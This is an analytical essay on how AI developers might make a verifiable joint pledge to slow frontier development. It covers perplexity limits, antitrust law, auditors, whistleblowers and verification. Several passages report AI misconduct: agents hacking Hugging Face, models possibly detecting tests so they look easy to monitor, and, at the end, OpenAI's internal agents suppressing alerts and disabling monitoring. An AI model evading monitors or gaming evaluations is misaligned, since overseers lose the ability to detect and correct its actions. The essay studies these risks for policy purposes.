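Even the frightened developer is harder to reassure when more companies sign. If six companies sign and a single defector spoils the benefit, that developer needs at least a 50% chance that all five rivals will comply. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 87% likely to keep its word.

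Some insiders want to slow down together. Axios reported that Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said people had to coordinate to survive it. But researchers don't make the final decision, and nobody outside the companies knows how their leaders would rank these outcomes.

### When does the promise start?

Anthropic made a pledge in June 2026 that applied only if every rival did the same. The blog Tech Trenches dismissed it in *Same Song, New Ticker* as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

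A more precise condition would be harder to dismiss. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. This meant that no country was bound before the others and no single country could block the agreement by refusing to join. It came into force in 2005 without the United States. AI developers could similarly agree that their pledge would take effect once, say, four of the six leading companies had signed.

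Every tonne of carbon dioxide avoided helps the climate a little, but a pledge to slow AI development could fail if just two companies kept racing, since they could be enough to produce an unfriendly AI. Companies could also leave a pledge without penalty, as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol. It was emitting far more than it had promised, so it gave notice in 2011 that it was leaving.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who also pause related work until they have adequate precautions. In the weakest version, only public pressure makes developers comply. In stronger versions, they sign an agreement, share a single auditor, or have a legal duty to pause.

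A pledge that makes every developer pause when one company's model fails a safety test would suit a danger that comes from methods they all use, since the other companies' models may then have the same problem. But it also gives each company a reason to avoid finding the danger, because a failed test would stop its own work. A shared auditor would help reduce that incentive.

Signatories would need a fast and reliable way to verify that the others are complying. Frontier developers are about seven weeks apart, so rivals could probably catch up with a company that cheated for two weeks, but they might not if it cheated for six months. Reliability matters because if the pledge lapses whenever someone breaks it, a false accusation could end it. If each of five signatories has a 10% chance per year of facing a credible but false accusation, there is a 41% chance of at least one in a year. A neutral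 party would have to investigate each accusation before the other signatories sped up again.

### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement not to build better products could look like one. According to one Lawfare article, a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, but is also the kind of cooperation most likely to cause antitrust trouble. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern about antitrust risk inside the companies, and cites Anthropic's request for guidance from regulators on which kinds of safety cooperation they would permit.

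A safety motive may not protect a joint pledge from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court held that the society couldn't justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could try to argue that their case is different, but their lawyers would have to warn them that they might lose.

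Antitrust law makes a penalty harder to arrange. Courts don't enforce illegal agreements, so a contract under which a company that breaks the pledge forfeits $10 billion might be unenforceable. Such a contract would also look more like a cartel than a loose statement of principles would.

The US government could give companies that join a pledge a defence against antitrust claims by sponsoring the pledge as a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. It used the Act this way in 2020 so that competing suppliers of medical equipment could coordinate during the pandemic. A law requiring every developer to slow down would also avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything. Both options depend on a government that wants a slowdown, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown.

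### Four proposals from 2026

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", for which he gave no figure. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, but committed Anthropic only to the first step. He wrote that some of the coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

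He thought the matter was urgent because a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers within 6 to 12 months. This is a personal estimate, but it gives some idea of how soon he thought a limit would have to work.

The White House accord of 29 September has six corporate signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. They agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor, and put a board committee in charge. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length, and none of the quoted text commits anyone to slow down. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories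 also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, though they promised to meet regularly to develop standards.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closest to describing a measurable pledge. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* of 22 November, he proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach "a certain concrete milestone".

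| Proposal | Shared measure | Limit | Proof | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | None yet | None | None yet | None |
| Amodei's first essay, September | None | On the rate of progress, with no figure | Embedded evaluators | None unless governments add one |
| White House accord, September | None | None | An outside auditor for each company | None |
| Pachocki's post, November | Perplexity, with other measurements | Proposed but not set | Not specified | None |

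Combining the proposals would fill some of the gaps, since Amodei's evaluators could check compliance with Pachocki's limit, but there would still be no penalty for breaking it. The companies' leaders also made broader promises in November but set no test for when to act on them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

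### What log-perplexity measures

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To score a model, a tester gives it text that it hasn't trained on and records the probability p it assigned to each token that actually followed. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

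Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that always gave it a probability of 0.5 would score −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this score. In the second case it is 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on a private sample of the company's code. The table shows each score as the constant probability that would produce it, assuming he used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

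| Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability for the right token | Model | Ability Pachocki linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | More than 45% | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model given open mathematical problems | Groundbreaking results |
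| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | None yet | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have accompanied large changes in what the models can do. Pachocki expects more such changes between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could produce many advances in training methods as soon as 2027, too quickly for research on monitoring to keep up.

Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, as Yudkowsky complained when the figures came out, so a limit of 0.70 would be a guess. But developers have struggled to write triggers for particular dangers, such as help with weapons, and a limit on general ability could stop them before they reached a danger nobody thought to test for.

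### What a limit on perplexity would miss

OpenAI concedes that perplexity scores have four weaknesses. They are hard to compare across companies, and they don't correspond to any task people care about. They also don't reflect improvements made after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Finally, nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve.

The most damaging problem for a pledge is that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. Training a model to reason at length makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's score, they could have kept the promise and still made most of the progress of those years. A limit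 would need a second measure that covers reinforcement learning. Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" allows for one but doesn't specify it.

Companies' scores are hard to compare partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. If two models' values of −ln p for a 1,000-byte passage each add up to 200, the models have predicted it equally well. But if one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first averages 0.80 per token and the second 1.00. Dividing by the number of bytes instead, and converting to bits, gives both about 0.29 bits per byte. Taylor and McCoy propose another correction in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. Neither correction helps if companies test on different text, and a company that trains on a lot of code will do well on a test made of code.

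Where to set the limit depends on the lowest possible score, which is unknown and above zero because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test would remove 13% of the remaining avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.30, but 38% if it were 0.60. In the second case, the same step might bring a much larger jump in ability.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) adds a mathematical objection. It proves that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models, because a model also gets a better score for being more confident when it is right. This matters less for a limit that several models approach over years than for a close comparison between two models.

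A pledge would also reverse companies' usual incentive to score well on tests. Under a limit, they would want their most capable model to score badly, and they could arrange this by testing an earlier version or keeping certain data out of training. The people checking compliance would need to make sure they had the right model.

### How rivals replied

Microsoft responded first with a number, reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft has access to OpenAI's test data and divides text in the same way. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this a special case and suggested that others might have to use bits per byte. He welcomed coordination but did not accept any particular limit.

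Anthropic didn't publish a score. Mowshowitz wanted it to, but thought securities law might explain its silence. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and new disclosures were legally risky during its "quiet period", which ran until 14 December. Meta's Alexandr Wang called for urgent progress on safety at about the same time, but Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* doesn't report him taking a position on perplexity.

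Although a rival has adopted the measure, nobody has adopted a limit. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how developers would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Pachocki's only example of a milestone was a successor to the tools that monitor a model's chain of thought. Eight days later, OpenAI wrote that the condition for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it still didn't propose a test.

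Such a test may be hardest to trust when developers need it. Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models approach 0.70, and models to get better at detecting tests. A model might therefore appear easy to monitor because it has detected the test.

Publishing the scores was a concession because, as Pachocki acknowledged, they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In the race model, this knowledge could lead a close rival to take fewer precautions, so a developer that publishes its score takes a risk unless a limit follows.

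### Giving insiders a breach to report

A precise pledge makes insiders more useful as whistleblowers. Pretraining teams watch a model's loss, which is essentially its log-perplexity, while the model trains. If their company had promised to stop at 0.70, a chart showing 0.69 would be evidence that it had broken the promise, and nobody would have to judge whether the model was dangerous. Without a threshold like this, an engineer who thinks the company is going "too fast" can offer only an opinion.

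Insiders can also see breaches that a company could hide from everyone else. Outside evaluators test only the model they are given, but staff would know if that model was last month's version, if another training run was under way in a different data centre, or if managers had relabelled capability work as safety research.

California law protects employees who report a breach of their company's published safety framework, so the law will help only if a company puts the limit in that document and not just in a joint press release. The signatories could also promise not to punish staff who report a suspected breach to an outside evaluator. American whistleblower laws mostly don't cover such conversations, and OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October has made some of their former colleagues afraid to have them.

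Evaluators and insiders can together deter a company that neither would deter alone. In a rough calculation from the Han model, deterring a developer who thinks the risk of disaster is 40% required a 44% chance of detection. If evaluators have a 30% chance of catching a breach, and insiders independently have a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. The benefit would be smaller if the company could evade both in the same way, for instance by telling very few people.

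Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is helpful, but it overstates the evaluators' independence. A bank supervisor works for the government, and the bank can't ask them to leave. If a company dislikes the findings of METR or another evaluator, it can redact them or end the arrangement, unless a law or a contract prevents it. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may also get a lenient one, as happened at Enron. One evaluator working for all the signatories would be harder to pressure and could compare their scores.

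### A delay that outsiders couldn't see

Anthropic's latest slowdown shows why proof matters. It postponed pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller experiments continued. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

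Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one. Anthropic alone also decides when its precautions are good enough. But the blog's author believes the company did delay something, because Anthropic had described a delay of more than a month in the document it filed before selling shares, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Securities law can make a listed company's pledge more credible, because investors can sue if the company lies about a pause, and an employee who reports the lie to the SEC may qualify for a reward. But Anthropic's filing also shows how companies react when a promise might have legal consequences. Mowshowitz found a passage in it telling investors that the company's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

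### Laws that turn promises into duties

SB 53's fines are too small to deter a frontier developer. California relied on older law in its first major case over escaped AI agents. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, arguing that the company's practices were a public nuisance and that its promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

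Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company had found, and that it had been open about its response.

If California wins its deception claim, companies could be liable for public promises about safety that they knew were false, even promises that weren't in an SB 53 framework. Losing profits would also hurt companies far more than SB 53's fines. But a court will probably take years to decide, and companies could protect themselves by making vaguer promises.

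The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, at least in its wording. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to write a framework, give it to the AI Office, and go ahead with developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is mandatory. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the AI Office's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

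The code has gaps too. Each developer defines what risk is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny, so the developers have no shared limit. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, though the AI Act still applies to the company.

### Who could order a stop?

No American statute explicitly lets an agency halt a training run because it is dangerous. For now, an order to halt one would most likely come from a judge in a case like California's. Lori Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November, so it is too early to say who could stop a developer under its final text.

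Anthropic wants a federal law that would let a regulator ban the release of models that are too dangerous, according to UA.News's report on the principles Amodei set out in November. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models for dangers that include loss of control, and companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Only the ban on release clearly gives someone outside the company the final decision, but an unfriendly AI could do its damage before release.

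Another of Amodei's principles deals with internal use. He wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, except for work on alignment, security and safety.

How much the wait slows a company depends on how much the new model would speed up its research. If the model would make research k times as fast, a wait of w days delays progress by w × (1 − 1/k) days. At k = 1.5, a 14-day wait delays progress by about 5 days and a 90-day wait by 30. At k = 3, the delays are about 9 and 60 days. So the rule has more effect as AI speeds up its own development, which is when a slowdown would be most valuable. But the delay can't exceed the wait, and a company can train several models in the time it takes Congress to pass a law.

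A waiting period is a simple rule with a date that evaluators and employees can check. The exception for safety research is harder to police because the same experiment can make a model both easier to control and more capable. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides which experiments count as safety research.

### Projects with few witnesses

A joint pledge covers only the developers that sign it. American companies are only months ahead of Chinese ones, so even if every American company kept the pledge, the delay would be limited unless China joined or Chinese developers slowed down once they had nobody to copy.

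Researchers who study how to verify an international agreement treat whistleblowers as one method among several. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres. It groups whistleblowers with satellite images and energy monitoring because none of these requires the suspected country's permission. A 2025 RAND report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues similarly combines monitoring built into or attached to AI chips with methods that rely on people, including whistleblower programmes, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them at once.

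Staff can reveal whether a data centre is training a forbidden model, while a satellite can show only a large building that uses a lot of electricity. But relying on staff to come forward is risky. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for 17 years before a senior scientist defected.

Small projects are harder to monitor by any method. Baker and colleagues considered AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. If better training methods let a team produce a dangerous model with far fewer, the project might not show up in energy data or chip sales. A limit on perplexity would still apply in principle. An employee of METR, speaking for himself, made much the same point to Mowshowitz's readers, arguing that perplexity is a better basis for pacing than computing power. But measuring perplexity requires access to the model, whereas a large data centre is visible from outside. A workable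 agreement would probably need to find projects by tracking computers and judge them by testing their models.

Fewer people also means fewer potential whistleblowers. If each person independently has a 5% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 64% in a group of 20, 23% in a group of five and 10% in a group of two. A company that wanted to hide a forbidden run would keep the group small, and AI is making that easier. OpenAI says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. If AI systems eventually do most of the research, a few managers might be able to break a pledge without any engineer knowing.

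Developers could use other AI systems to watch for breaches of the pledge, and OpenAI took a step toward this when it introduced automated monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. But according to the Associated Press account of California's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An AI whose goals conflict with its developer's can't be trusted to report its own misconduct, and managers who want to break a pledge could switch off a system that reports breaches accurately.
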